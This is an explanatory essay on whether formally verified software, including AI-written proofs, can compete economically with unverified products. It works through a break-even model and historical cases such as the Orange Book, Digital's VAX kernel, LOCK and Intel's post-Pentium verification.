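# Whether formally verified AI tools can compete with unverified AI products

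## What is being compared, and when proof pays for itself

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer program or model meets a written description of what it must do. Someone writes the description, and then a person or, more recently, an AI system writes the proof. A separate program checks every step. Researchers have built a verified operating-system kernel, a verified C compiler and verified cryptographic code this way. Nearly all other software that people buy or download comes without a proof. Its makers test it, fix what breaks and rely on their reputation to sell it.

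Formal verification has historically cost far more than testing. AI systems can now write much of a proof, which reopens the question of whether a verified product can compete on price and usefulness with an unverified one that does the same narrow job. People buying compression software or a program that reads chest X-rays want a product that works, so a proof has to justify its cost by helping the product do that.

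### One small program

The factorial of n is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. In *Software is Infrastructure*, Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025) wrote factorial programs in Haskell and OCaml using the same rule, which returns 1 if n is 0 and otherwise returns n times the factorial of n − 1. They used each program to compute the factorial of 30. Haskell returned 265252859812191058636308480000000, which is correct. OCaml returned 458793068007522304, which is more than 500 trillion times too small.

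The two texts mean the same thing, but the languages handle whole numbers differently. Haskell here lets a whole number grow to any size, while OCaml on an ordinary computer stores it in 63 bits and discards whatever does not fit. The factorial of 20 fits but the factorial of 21 does not, so both versions would pass a test of every input from 0 to 20.

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program must do. Here it could be that the program returns the factorial of n for every whole number n from 0 upwards. To prove this, we first check that the program returns 1 for 0, which is right by definition. We then show that if it is right for one number, it is also right for the next, because it multiplies the correct answer by that next number. So it is right for 1, then for 2, and so on for every whole number, which is more inputs than any amount of testing could cover.

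Try the same argument on the OCaml version and it fails at the word "multiplies", since OCaml's multiplication stops agreeing with arithmetic once the result outgrows 63 bits. The programmer then has two ways out. Switching to unlimited whole numbers rescues the proof and slows the program down. Cutting the specification back to inputs from 0 to 20 rescues the proof too, for a less useful product. (Neither specification covers −1, by the way. Given −1, both versions count downwards until the computer runs out of room, and the proof still stands.)

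A *proof checker*, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, catches mistakes in long proofs by accepting only steps that follow by fixed rules. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, which is why Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considered proof-writing an ideal job for AI. When a language model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. But no checker can judge the specification. The Lean reference manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and Lean checks only the first.

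The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved. For the factorial program, it includes the compiler, the processor and the assumption that the machine's whole numbers behave like those in the proof. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the trusted base of a real product, the seL4 operating-system kernel: about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines that start the machine up, the hardware itself, and any device that can write to memory without going through the processor. The developers regard the list as an advantage because an inspector can concentrate on a few small items instead of many thousands of lines. That seems right, though an attacker can use the list to concentrate on the same items.

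In April 2026 a programmer tested lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that ten AI agents had written and proved correct on their own, and wrote up the result as *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. One of lean-zip's main theorems holds that, for any data under one gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing gives back the original. The programmer removed the proofs and had another AI agent attack the code, mostly by fuzzing, which means running a program on many malformed inputs. After 105 million runs the agent had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. It had found a crash in the part that reads archive headers, which had no proofs, and a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. The theorem by itself also doesn't show that lean-zip compresses anything, since it would hold for a pair of programs that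 left the data unchanged.

Proof checking can also go wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few lines of nonsense that Lean accepted as a finished proof. One of Lean's text-handling functions behaved differently when compiled than in its logical definition. The security firm used this mismatch to derive a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. The core of the checker was sound. The proof relied on an option that lets compiled code settle a step, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. Anyone who asked Lean to list the proof's assumptions would have seen this reliance on the compiler. Lean's developers closed the issue within five days.

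### Verified tools and their rivals

A verified AI tool is a narrow-purpose product that carries a proof, and the proof can attach to it in different places.

Lean-zip is AI-written code with a proof, and the finished product is an ordinary program with no AI running inside it. AI can also prove properties of existing code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A security property usually demands less than functional correctness, which requires a program to compute exactly what its specification requires.

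A learned model with a proved bound comes with a narrower guarantee. Nobody can write a specification for "this X-ray shows pneumonia", so engineers train a neural network on examples instead. They can then prove, for instance, that changing the image by less than a certain amount will not change the network's answer, but that answer may still be wrong.

Engineers can also leave a learned model unproved and check its outputs with a proved safeguard. In an insulin pump, for example, a neural network could suggest each dose, and a small proved program could block any dose above a safe limit. The proof would show that the program enforces the limit, but trials would still be needed to test whether the network suggests good doses.

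The unverified competitor does the same job but is backed by evidence other than proof. Ordinary zlib, for example, has been in use for decades, and the security firm 7ASecurity has audited its code, its release process and the ways an attacker might reach it. The audit's findings include an integer overflow and a silent buffer overrun, both rated low in severity. Google's OSS-Fuzz service, running since 2016, has found tens of thousands of bugs in open-source projects. In *From finding to fixing*, Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced that Google was combining the service with CodeMender, an AI agent for code security, to supply patches along with the bug reports.

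Rushby (2007) points out in *What Use is Verified Software?* that a proof usually supports an unconditional claim about a stated property, such as that a program will never hit a run-time error. Testing supports a probabilistic claim about the behaviour of the whole system, such as 95% confidence that a nuclear plant's protection system fails less than once in a thousand demands. A system can fail even when all its programs are correct, because the specification may have left out something that mattered. It can also be satisfactory with incorrect programs in it, if the rest of the system keeps their faults from doing harm. The value of a proof to a buyer therefore depends on how much less often the whole system fails, rather than on how many bugs the proof removes.

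### Time, expertise and performance

Proof takes time, and most of its benefit arrives near the end, when the main theorem is proved, whereas testing finds bugs on the first afternoon. *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, an account of sales calls by Galois, a company that sells this work, describes clients who ask what they would get for a modest sum in a few months. The honest reply was often "some definitions". The work is also hard to estimate. On a cryptographic library for Amazon, Galois proved a result for a fixed set of key sizes and then for keys of any size. The second proof took nearly as much work as the first, although the two theorems look almost identical. When the program changes, the proof may also have to change.

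Verified tools are at a disadvantage partly because few people have the expertise to write the proofs. Kleppmann guessed that a few hundred people in the world could write proofs on the scale of the seL4 kernel's. Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) analysed 29 of their 30 interviews with practitioners in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*. Ten interviewees brought up cost relative to benefit as an obstacle to adoption, and one called verification "ridiculously expensive". More than half of the interviewees help to build the tools they use, so if anything the sample leans towards enthusiasm. AI relieves part of the shortage of expertise, but Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification firm, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing assumptions, which still takes skill.

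The performance penalty is the speed, accuracy, features or early release that the maker gives up to make the proof possible. It is not inevitable. Lean (2026) describes SampCert, a verified program that generates the random noise used to hide individuals in published statistics. For one standard type of noise, SampCert runs more than twice as fast as diffprivlib, an existing library for the same purpose. Amazon uses SampCert in a commercial service. One of Brugger's interviewees spoke of verification "unlocking faster or more optimized code", presumably because engineers take more risks when a checker will catch their mistakes.

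### The break-even condition

Galois describes a break-even line, different for each client, above which a proof project makes sense. For a product on sale to many buyers one can write the line down:

F/n + g ≤ q · b · Δp · L

The left side is what the proof costs each buyer. The maker has to recover F, the added cost of verification, from n buyers, so each pays F/n more. Each buyer also loses g, the value lost to slower, weaker or later software. The right side is what the buyer expects to gain. L is the loss from a failure and Δp is the reduction in the chance of a failure over the product's life, so the proof prevents an average loss of Δp · L. The buyer would have borne only a share b of that loss, and believes in only a share q of the benefit.

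Here is a base case. It is illustrative, and its numbers describe no actual product.

| Term | Meaning | Base case |
|---|---|---|
| F | Added cost of verification | $4 million |
| n | Number of buyers | 1,000 |
| g | Value each buyer loses to slower, weaker or later software | $1,000 |
| Δp | Reduction in the chance of a failure over the product's life | 1% |
| L | Loss from that failure | $1 million |
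| b | Share of the loss that falls on the buyer | 0.5 |
| q | Share of the benefit the buyer believes in | 1 |

The 4 million dollars come from 10,000 lines of code at 400 dollars a line. A study in the survey *QED at Large* (2020) judged about that many lines feasible with a proof assistant. Kleppmann calculates half a person-day per line for seL4, which comes to 400 dollars if a day of expert time costs 800 dollars. Dividing F among 1,000 buyers gives 4,000 dollars each, and adding g brings the left side to 5,000 dollars. The right side, 1 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 1,000,000, is also 5,000 dollars, so the verified product breaks even.

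The condition makes the simplifying assumptions that all buyers are alike and indifferent to risk and that the maker earns no extra profit. It also includes the later upkeep of the proof in F. A flat price per line understates the cost of proving ambitious specifications. *QED at Large* cites work on seL4 in which the length of a proof grew with the square of the size of the property.

Even so, the result depends heavily on L, the loss. The loss figures in *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a bug-finding tool, include 4.88 million dollars for a data breach and 7,560 dollars for a typical incident at a small or medium-sized firm. In the base case, using the breach figure as L raises the right side to 24,400 dollars, nearly five times the cost, while using the smaller figure lowers it to about 38 dollars. This fits what Brugger and colleagues heard from practitioners, 22 of whom named the criticality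 of the software as a key test of whether verification is useful.

The term b accounts for losses that fall on people other than the buyer. Kleppmann calls bugs a negative externality because developers create them and users suffer from them. Buyers can pass on losses too. When a hospital's software leaks records, for example, much of the harm falls on patients. In the base case, each copy of the verified product prevents 10,000 dollars of expected loss at a cost of 5,000, but the buyer gets only half of that benefit and so has no reason to prefer it. With between 445 and 999 buyers, the proof would be worth its price overall, but buyers would still turn it down because their own share of the benefit would be less than the cost.

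On q, Galois remarks that a client usually cannot understand the theorem it is paying for. Some clients see no benefit in the first place. A leader at one maker of high-assurance systems told a Galois employee that the company neither won nor lost sales because of reliability or security. In a market like that, the right side is close to zero, however good the proof is.

Later sections change one term at a time. AI-written proofs lower F, for instance, and liability law can raise b.

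### The same money spent otherwise

Even if verification passes the break-even test, the maker might have done better to spend the 4 million dollars on something else. Regehr (2011) made this point in *Why Verify Software?*, as a criticism of fellow verification researchers and of Regehr's own talks. Regehr argued that to show verification makes software safer, one would have to show that the flaws it finds are dangerous, that ordinary testing would have missed them before release, and that a dollar spent on verification adds more safety than a dollar spent on other improvements. One would also have to rule out side effects, such as managers using the proof to justify a faster schedule. For Regehr, the purpose of verification is to reduce overall cost, since getting rid of the software would be enough if the only aim were to minimise damage from bugs.

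The blog post *Software quality* (2018) applies the same reasoning to the Mars Climate Orbiter, a $300 million probe lost to a single bug. Spending another billion dollars on formal verification might have saved it, but that money could have paid for three more missions to Mars. The billion-dollar figure is hypothetical, and a much cheaper check might have caught the bug, which is more reason to try cheap checks first.

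The break-even condition can show why the order matters. Suppose that 400,000 dollars of fuzzing and auditing would remove 0.6 of the 1 percentage point of risk in the base case. Each buyer would pay 400 dollars for a benefit worth 3,000. A proof could then remove only the remaining 0.4 of a point, which is worth 2,000 dollars to each buyer, but it would still cost each of them 5,000. Galois says from experience that cheap techniques are very effective, that many projects hardly use them, and that a client without a test suite should probably not start with a proof. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends verifying small, widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines, alongside other measures that scale further and deliver results sooner. Δp must therefore measure the improvement over a rival that has already spent its money sensibly. That rival is also improving,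 since the AI systems that write proofs can also find and patch bugs.

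## The American government tries to create a market for proven software, 1983–1997

In 1983 the US Department of Defense published a set of grades for the security of computer systems and invited manufacturers to submit their products. The top grade required a mathematical proof. The officials who ran the scheme expected customers to pay for high grades, so that manufacturers would seek higher grades and the government could buy proven systems off the shelf. By 1998 only four evaluations had resulted in the top grade.

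The scheme grew out of a security problem with shared computers. In the 1960s time-sharing let many people use one machine at once from separate terminals. The armed services wanted to keep secret and unclassified work on the same machine without letting uncleared users see the secrets, but test teams broke the security of existing systems whenever they tried. In 1972 a panel led by the consultant James P. Anderson estimated that the Air Force was losing $100 million a year because it had no machine it could trust with both kinds of work, and proposed an $8 million research programme (MacKenzie and Pottinger, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, 1997).

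The panel assumed that the government would write specifications and contractors would build to them. Lipner, in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015), finds it surprising that the panel's report did not discuss the commercial computer industry, which treated the government as one customer among many. In the late 1970s Stephen Walker, a Pentagon official, changed the plan so that manufacturers would design their own products and government evaluators would grade them. The Computer Security Center, set up in 1981 inside the National Security Agency (NSA), would do the grading.

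### The Orange Book

The grades were officially named the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, but most people called them the Orange Book, after the color of the cover. Schaefer, one of the contributors, recalls earlier drafts in powder blue, white and "a sickly shade of olive green" in the memoir *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* The grades applied explicitly to stand-alone computers, which became a problem once offices began to link their machines.

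There were seven classes. The counts below are sums of Lipner's yearly figures for 1984 to 1998. They include repeat evaluations of new versions, as well as a few databases and network components.

| Class | Main requirement added | Evaluations completed |
|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection or none | – |
| C1 | Users decide who may share their files | 1 |
| C2 | Audit records, and no remains of deleted files in new ones | 32 |
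| B1 | Secrecy labels, with rules that users cannot switch off | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design matches the model | 5 |
| A1 | A proof that the design matches the model | 4 |

The rules for labels came from a model that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed at MITRE, a government-funded research centre. Every file and running program has a label. From lowest to highest, the labels are unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret. A program may read only files labelled at or below its own level, and write only to files labelled at or above it.

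Each read moves information from a file to a program with an equal or higher label, and each write moves it from a program to a file with an equal or higher label, so no series of reads and writes can move information to a lower label. Even if a user with access to secrets unknowingly runs a malicious program, that program cannot copy a secret document into an unclassified file.

The argument assumes that the labels do not change. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary System Z, which responds to any request by relabelling every file and program at the lowest level. McLean claimed that System Z satisfied the model's basic theorem while protecting nothing. Specialists disputed whether this refuted the model. The main theorem of lean-zip, the compression library, has a similar weakness, because it would also hold for a program that compressed nothing.

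To reach A1, a manufacturer had to write a formal description of the system's design and use an approved proof tool to show that the description was consistent with the security model. It also had to look for *covert channels*, which are ways of passing information without an ordinary read or write. For example, a program that handles secrets can send part of a message by keeping the processor busy until a chosen time. An unclassified program receives it by noting when its own turn starts. Developers in the 1970s found that they could slow these channels down but not remove them all, and that blocking them often slowed the system for legitimate users.

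The proof stopped at the design. Drafts of the Orange Book had included a further class, A2, for systems with proved source code, but the final version mentioned this only as a possibility beyond A1. Code proof was too slow. In one project that used Gypsy, a proof tool from the University of Texas, specialists verified between two and six lines a day, and fewer than 200 people could do such work. At that pace a kernel of 50,000 lines would have taken them between 35 and 104 person-years. (Kleppmann's figure for seL4, two lines a day, falls in the same range about a quarter of a century later.)

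Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built theorem provers, called the arrangement a "travesty of mathematical proof" because nobody had to show that the running program implemented the proved design. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI defended it. He argued that by the time anyone had proved a system down to the code, its maker would be three or four versions ahead, and that code proofs were worthless if the design was wrong.

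### Getting a rating

A team of government evaluators reviewed each product and decided whether it met the requirements of its class. Many of the manufacturers' security staff had followed the drafting and thought they knew what to expect. The 1982 draft listed IBM's RACF, which controlled access to files on mainframes, as a likely C2 product, but two years later the evaluators rated it C1. According to Lipner, people at the time mostly discussed its failure to ensure that new files contained no data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this control would slow the machine too much, but a competing product, ACF2, included it and received a C2 rating.

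Other disputes were about the criteria's wording. Manufacturers and evaluators argued about questions such as whether the rules applied to operators who already had physical access to the machine. The shared electronic forum where they argued collected more than 2,500 entries. One evaluator wrote in 1988 that "security relevant" covered "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". By the mid-1980s evaluators also wanted detailed design documents for C2 and B1 systems, although the written criteria required little design documentation at those levels. Companies hired people to produce documents that satisfied the evaluators but that their own programmers did not use.

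Evaluation was slow. By 1990 the center was completing about five evaluations a year, according to *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1991 report *Computers at Risk*. A product took three to six years to develop, and evaluation tended to come late, so a newer product had often replaced it by the time it was rated. Many evaluators had little experience of building complex systems. One member of the center's staff told the report's committee, "We don't speed things up." Evaluation for the highest rating, A1, took even longer. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, received that rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation.

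In 1987 the government set a more modest goal. Under the slogan "C2 by '92", a directive required federal agencies and their contractors to have C2 protection by 1992 on multi-user computers that held classified or sensitive information. Completed evaluations rose from three in 1989 to seventeen in 1994, and 46 of the 76 in the table came after 1992. Lipner judges that the policy worked more or less by default. Manufacturers put their standard operating systems through C2 evaluation, so agencies could hardly buy one that had not been evaluated.

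But C2 involved no proof. Its features, such as audit records, are common today, and Lipner leaves open whether manufacturers would have added them anyway. In the late 1990s independent researchers began to publish security holes in commercial products, and the evaluated products resisted attack no better than the others. In terms of the break-even condition, the government had increased the number of rated products, but there was little evidence that the rating reduced the chance of failure. An international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book at the end of the decade.

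### Digital's VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation was a major computer manufacturer with many customers for its VAX machines. Its security kernel was a *virtual-machine monitor*, a layer of software that divides one computer into several simulated ones. Each simulated VAX could run one of Digital's ordinary operating systems at its own level of secrecy. Customers could therefore keep their existing programs, which most systems built for A1 did not allow.

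Digital conceived the project in 1981 and had a research prototype running by 1984. Karger, Zurko and colleagues, who built the kernel, reported in 1990 that it ran fast enough for them to do much of its development in virtual machines on it. This is good evidence that people could work on it all day, although the developers had strong reasons to be patient with their own product. When customers began full field tests in late 1989, the kernel had grown to almost 50,000 executable statements. The developers described the tests as highly successful and believed that the kernel could earn an A1 rating.

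Digital cancelled the kernel project in 1990. Steven Lipner, the manager who made the decision and who later wrote a history of the Orange Book, explained his reasons to MacKenzie and Pottinger. The kernel ran on machines that were near the end of their life, and were slow and expensive compared with the newest VAX models. To save time, the team had left out Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in an office, and potential customers complained. Digital was also about to offer a time-sharing system to buyers who had largely moved to workstations. Export rules for systems rated B3 or A1 would probably have obstructed sales even to close NATO allies.

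Digital planned to deal with these problems, but Lipner did not believe that sales would ever cover the cost. Some colleagues thought there were enough buyers. Since nobody tried to sell the kernel, there is no way to tell who was right.

Building a new kernel for a mainstream computer to A1 standards took nine years, and in that time the rest of the industry changed what it sold. The proof does not seem to have caused the delay, since the product was late even though the team never finished the formal specification, which would have run to more than 12,000 lines. The evaluators did not cause it either, because Digital cancelled the kernel before it had completed an evaluation.

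### LOCK, hour by hour

The best accounts of what an A1 system cost come from LOCK, the Logical Coprocessing Kernel, which the NSA's security center paid for. Honeywell won the contract in 1987 and spun the team off as Secure Computing Corporation two years later. Because this was a government contract, staff had to record their hours against more than 300 tasks. *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) sorts these records into categories and matches them with the amount of code and the number of flaws.

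Developing LOCK cost about $23 million up to 1992. The formal work took 37,581 hours, which added 58% to the labour cost of the security-critical software and about 22% to the labour cost of all the software. The government wanted LOCK to run at at least 80% of the speed of a comparable Unix system, and it reached 97%. The comparison somewhat favours LOCK, because LOCK had an extra processor to make its security decisions.

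Smith also recorded which activities found the flaws in multilevel security, the mechanism that keeps secret and unclassified data apart.

| Activity | Hours | Share of multilevel-security flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the system specifications | 14,866 | 21% |
| Writing the formal specifications | 21,635 | 25% |
| Proofs | 6,729 | 25% |
| Matching the specifications to the code | 9,217 | 18% |
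| Integration, testing and debugging | 27,395 | 11% |

The three formal activities (formal specifications, proofs and matching) found 68% of these flaws. They found more than four times as many flaws per hour as testing did. However, testers were also looking for other things, and they tested LOCK only lightly. The company later tested a successor product more systematically and found numerous flaws in the same mechanism.

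These results give some support to both sides of the argument about design proof. As Neumann expected, the proofs caught many mistakes in the design. But staff found 18% of the flaws by matching the specifications to the code, even though they matched only part of it, as Boyer and Moore would have predicted. Some of the team also doubted the soundness of the Gypsy checker, and the machine-checked proofs were too long for anyone to check by hand. The team had more success with proofs written for other mathematicians to read.

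Design proof was at least cheap by later standards. The formal work on LOCK took about a third of an hour for each of its roughly 116,000 lines of security-critical code. At the base case's rate of 800 dollars for an eight-hour day, that is about 32 dollars a line, compared with 400 for the proof of seL4's code.

LOCK never completed an A1 evaluation, because the evaluators might have demanded expensive revisions and a small new company could not take that risk. By the early 1990s customers were also buying networked PCs instead of the shared machines that LOCK was designed to secure. The company turned LOCK into the Standard Mail Guard, a device that passed email between secret and unclassified networks, and military sites began to use it in 1994. Buyers accepted the formal documents and independent testing in place of an official rating.

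Converting LOCK into a mail guard showed that the proof covered little of the product. Smith reports that LOCK had been too unreliable for serious use, and that about half of the work on the mail guard went into reliability and speed. In one 90-day period, staff found about 205 flaws in the mail guard, only 24 of which concerned multilevel security. Worse, a mail guard exists to let selected messages through the barrier between secret and unclassified information, so its software had to bypass the rule that the proof was about. At first the theorem established, roughly, that the system enforced the rule except when the mail software ignored it. Later versions made the proof relevant again by adding a specification of how the guard itself should behave.

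### What buyers paid for

Neither Digital nor Secure Computing had many customers waiting for an A1 system. The National Academies committee, which interviewed manufacturers around 1990, explained that security was expensive to develop and that a company introducing a secure product could charge extra for only a year or two before customers expected the same from everyone. Buyers also found speed, ease of use and new features easier to appreciate than protection against an attack they had never experienced.

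Government agencies bought in much the same way. The committee looked at 30 government requests for proposals from 1989. Five had no security requirements, and 13 specified official security standards. The Air Force dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers because no product on sale met it. Sybase spent five years on a secure database intended to earn a B1 rating, and the Air Force adopted it before the evaluators had finished writing the criteria for databases. Since agencies would buy unrated products, manufacturers lost little by not having a rating.

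The government also made strong security harder to sell abroad. Any system rated B3 or above needed individual export approval under the rules for munitions. Officials approved every application, about 15 a year, in the three years the committee examined. The rules could still deter a manufacturer that earned half its revenue overseas, because adding B3 security to a mainstream product would have meant seeking approval for every foreign sale.

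Companies had their own reasons for not wanting multilevel security. The committee lists typical corporate incidents, such as an employee who took money from customers to reduce their bills, or one who copied a tape of personnel records. In each case the culprit had legitimate access to the data, so even a perfectly proved A1 kernel would not have stopped them. Banks worried more about someone altering their records than about someone reading them, and they had no use for the military's system of clearances.

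Another explanation concerns what buyers knew about the products. In his 1970 paper on the "market for lemons", George Akerlof analyzed what happens when sellers of used cars know which cars are bad and buyers do not. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer who was not on the 1972 panel, applied the idea to security products in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the products on sale are proven. A proven product costs 8,000 dollars to make and is worth 10,000 to a buyer, while an unproven one costs 3,000 and is worth 4,000. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, 7,000 dollars. At that price, the makers of proven products lose money and leave the market. Buyers then realise that only unproven products remain, and the price falls to 4,000 or less. Proven products disappear even though buyers would have paid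 enough to cover their cost if they could have recognised them.

The Orange Book gave buyers an official grade for quality they could not judge themselves, but Honeywell's experience suggests that the grade was not enough to create a market for proven software. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to earn an A1 rating, sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When the company planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would increase sales by at most 5% over a B3 rating, so it dropped the formal work and aimed for B3. A1 differs from B3 mainly in requiring more evidence and adds almost no features for users, so the estimate comes close to measuring demand for proof alone, though it is one company's guess about a small military market.

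### The Ada mandate

No rule ever required agencies to buy A1 systems, but the Department of Defense did try to compel the use of the programming language Ada. Its projects used hundreds of languages in the 1970s, and it paid for the design of a new one to replace them. Ada, standardised in 1983, has strict rules that let the compiler reject many common mistakes, and it checks for others while the program runs. Ada programs do not come with a proof, but the policy rested on a similar hope that military demand for a more careful way of building software would lead the commercial market to adopt it too.

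The Defense Department first required Ada for new mission-critical systems in 1983, starting in 1984. A 1987 directive made it the single common language for weapons, intelligence and command systems. Other software also had to use Ada unless another approved language would cost less over the life of the system. Congress then passed a law requiring all Defense Department software to be written in Ada from June 1991 where this was cost-effective, unless a designated official granted an exemption.

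To get a waiver, a project had to submit an analysis of costs and risks. Off-the-shelf commercial software did not need a waiver, and this exception mattered more as the Pentagon bought more commercial products. Some projects used other languages without requesting a waiver.

Ada became established in weapons and aircraft. Elsewhere, programmers chose C and later C++, and companies that sold tools and training followed them. A National Research Council committee reviewed the policy in *Ada and Beyond* (1997). It thought Ada worked well for warfighting software and recommended keeping the requirement there, but dropping it for the Department's other software, where commercial developers mostly used other languages. Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary responsible, ended the requirement altogether in April 1997. Project managers could then choose a language on engineering grounds.

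### Enforcement, features or delay

One could blame weak enforcement for all of this. Agencies did waive their security requirements, and "C2 by '92" suggests that manufacturers responded when a rule had some force. Determined government buying also created a market for at least one narrow product, the STU-III secure telephone, although that product did not depend on a proof. The NSA involved manufacturers in the design, and the first telephones went on sale less than three years after the contracts. According to the National Academies committee, the price of secure communications fell from over $10,000 per unit to about $2,000, and the Defense Department bought several thousand of the telephones in 1990 alone.

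Ada shows the limits of that approach, since even an act of Congress did not get commercial programmers to use the language. *NetTop 8 Years Later*, a retrospective on a later NSA project, describes the government market as far too small to have any real influence on successful commercial vendors, and Lipner reaches the same conclusion about the Orange Book. The small market also left few buyers to share the cost of a proof. At $800 a day, LOCK's formal work would have cost about $3.8 million, which is $3,800 each for the 1,000 buyers in the base case but at least $125,000 each for the 30 or fewer who bought SCOMP.

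Better enforcement would have sold more A1 systems to the military, but it would not have given companies a reason to want them. The required features look like the larger problem. Even some military users struggled with them. In an experiment with military email, the Naval Research Laboratory found a system based on the Bell–LaPadula model almost unusable. Designers could make such systems practical only by adding exceptions to the rules, and each exception weakened the proof's guarantee.

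Delays mostly hurt sales to the few customers who did want multilevel security. By the time an A1 product was ready, they could often buy something newer and cheaper without the rating. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which slow development and evaluation made secure products expensive and out of date, buyers waived their requirements, and the shrinking market raised the cost of each copy further. Faster evaluation would have helped Blacker, but not the VAX kernel or LOCK, which never completed evaluation. The LOCK project did its proofs alongside the programming, and formal work took up only 18% of the software hours. Most of the delay came from building a new operating system, which a company can avoid by verifying a smaller program or a product it already sells.

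## Chip makers, railways and aircraft builders pay for proof, 1994–2012

While the Pentagon was giving up on its Ada mandate, three industries were voluntarily paying for proofs. Intel used them to check the arithmetic in its processors, the Paris transport operator RATP used them to automate a métro line, and Airbus used them to replace some of the tests on its flight software. Each applied proof to the riskiest part of something it was going to sell or run anyway.

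### The Pentium division bug

A processor divides much as people do long division, one digit at a time. Intel's Pentium looked up each digit in a table built into the chip. Some entries were missing, and a division that reached one of them read 0 instead of 2. For example, dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 should give 1.33382, but a faulty Pentium returned 1.33374.

Intel said in 1994 that an error in a script had left five entries out of the table. Shirriff examined the circuitry in *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) and found 16 missing entries, five of which trigger the bug. He attributed the omission to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition. Either way, an attempt to prove that the table covered every case would have failed because of the missing entries.

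Intel called the bug "an extremely minor technical problem" and at first restricted replacements. After weeks of criticism it agreed to replace everyone's faulty chips. Intel's annual report for *1994* puts the pretax charge at $475 million, which covered the replacements and the write-off of unsold stock. Customers did not desert the Pentium. According to The Moscow Times' *Minor Chip Flaw Major Cost for Intel*, the company shipped twice as many that quarter as in the one before. The money went on swapping chips, because Intel could not send out a correction for a table inside a processor it had already sold. (It can repair some faults this way today. As Bernardi and colleagues point out, its processors run microcode, a layer of built-in software that the company can patch.)

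### Proof becomes routine in chip design

The Intel engineers Kama and Kaivola (2021) date the company's focus on verifying arithmetic to this bug. Testing could not give the same assurance, because an instruction that combines two 80-bit numbers has 2^160 possible inputs, and before the first chips exist engineers can test only a simulation of the design. In *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (2009), Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues describe a full-chip simulation that ran at two or three cycles a second. All the cycles a large server farm simulated during a project equalled a few minutes of running time on one finished processor.

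Intel's main alternative is *symbolic simulation*, which feeds letters into the circuit instead of the 0s and 1s of ordinary simulation and works out a formula for each wire. If a one-bit adder has inputs a and b, for example, the formula for its sum wire is "a or b, but not both", so a single run covers all four combinations of inputs. The engineer then checks the formula against the specification. For multiplication and division the formulas grow too large, so engineers split the calculation into steps and prove each one correct.

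The Pentium 4, launched in 2000, was the first chip on which Intel used formal verification on a large scale. Bentley, in *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor*, reports more than 10,000 proofs, concentrated on floating-point arithmetic and instruction decoding, where earlier chips had reached customers with bugs. Intel found 7,855 logic bugs before sending the design for manufacture, just over 100 of them through the proofs. Bentley thinks about 20 of those would have escaped every other check at that stage. One, in the multiplication instruction, would have appeared about once in 500 million trillion random multiplications. That bug and a similar one in the addition instruction could each have led to another recall like the one in 1994.

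On the Core i7, Intel went further and replaced most of the testing of one major block with proof. This block, the execution cluster, carries out the calculations for more than 2,700 internal instructions. Kaivola's team kept some simple tests for the early stages but dropped coverage-driven testing, in which engineers list every interesting situation they can think of and run random inputs until most of them have occurred.

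The team had an economic reason for going this far, because a proof saves money on testing only if it replaces the testing. A proof done on top of thorough testing finds few new bugs and looks like a poor investment. Proving only some aspects of a block also saves little, because testers still have to work through their whole list of situations, which is how they expect to come across the ones nobody listed.

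The work took about 20 person-years, and the team was about the size of an ordinary testing team, "perhaps slightly on the high side". At the base case's 800 dollars a day and 220 working days a year, that comes to roughly 3.5 million dollars, less than 1% of the Pentium charge. Intel would have spent most of that on testers anyway, so the added cost, F in the break-even condition, was close to zero.

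Five bugs got past the proofs. Tests of the full chip design caught two, and three reached the first silicon, fewer than from any other block. In three of the five cases the specification was wrong, and in the other two the team had not yet finished the relevant proof. Intel engineers are describing their own success here, but they list each bug they missed, which few vendors do.

Intel's costs were low largely because it had built up proofs and techniques for arithmetic over several generations of chips. *Formal Methods* (2009), a survey of industrial projects by Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, describes a similar saving at Rockwell Collins, which makes avionics. Its first verified processor, the AAMP5, took more than 300 hours per instruction, partly because the engineers were learning the tool. On the next processor, the time per instruction fell almost tenfold for the 54 of 80 instructions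 they proved, but the old techniques failed on more complex instructions. NASA sponsored both experiments, so they are weaker evidence than Intel's work of what a company will pay for.

In the 1980s, the British chip maker Inmos developed the floating-point unit of its T800 chip by proof and by conventional methods at the same time. The formal version was ready at least three months sooner, and each month of delay cost an estimated $1 million. Users later found two bugs in its microcode. Both entered after the proof, one through a translation program and the other when an engineer improved the code by hand.

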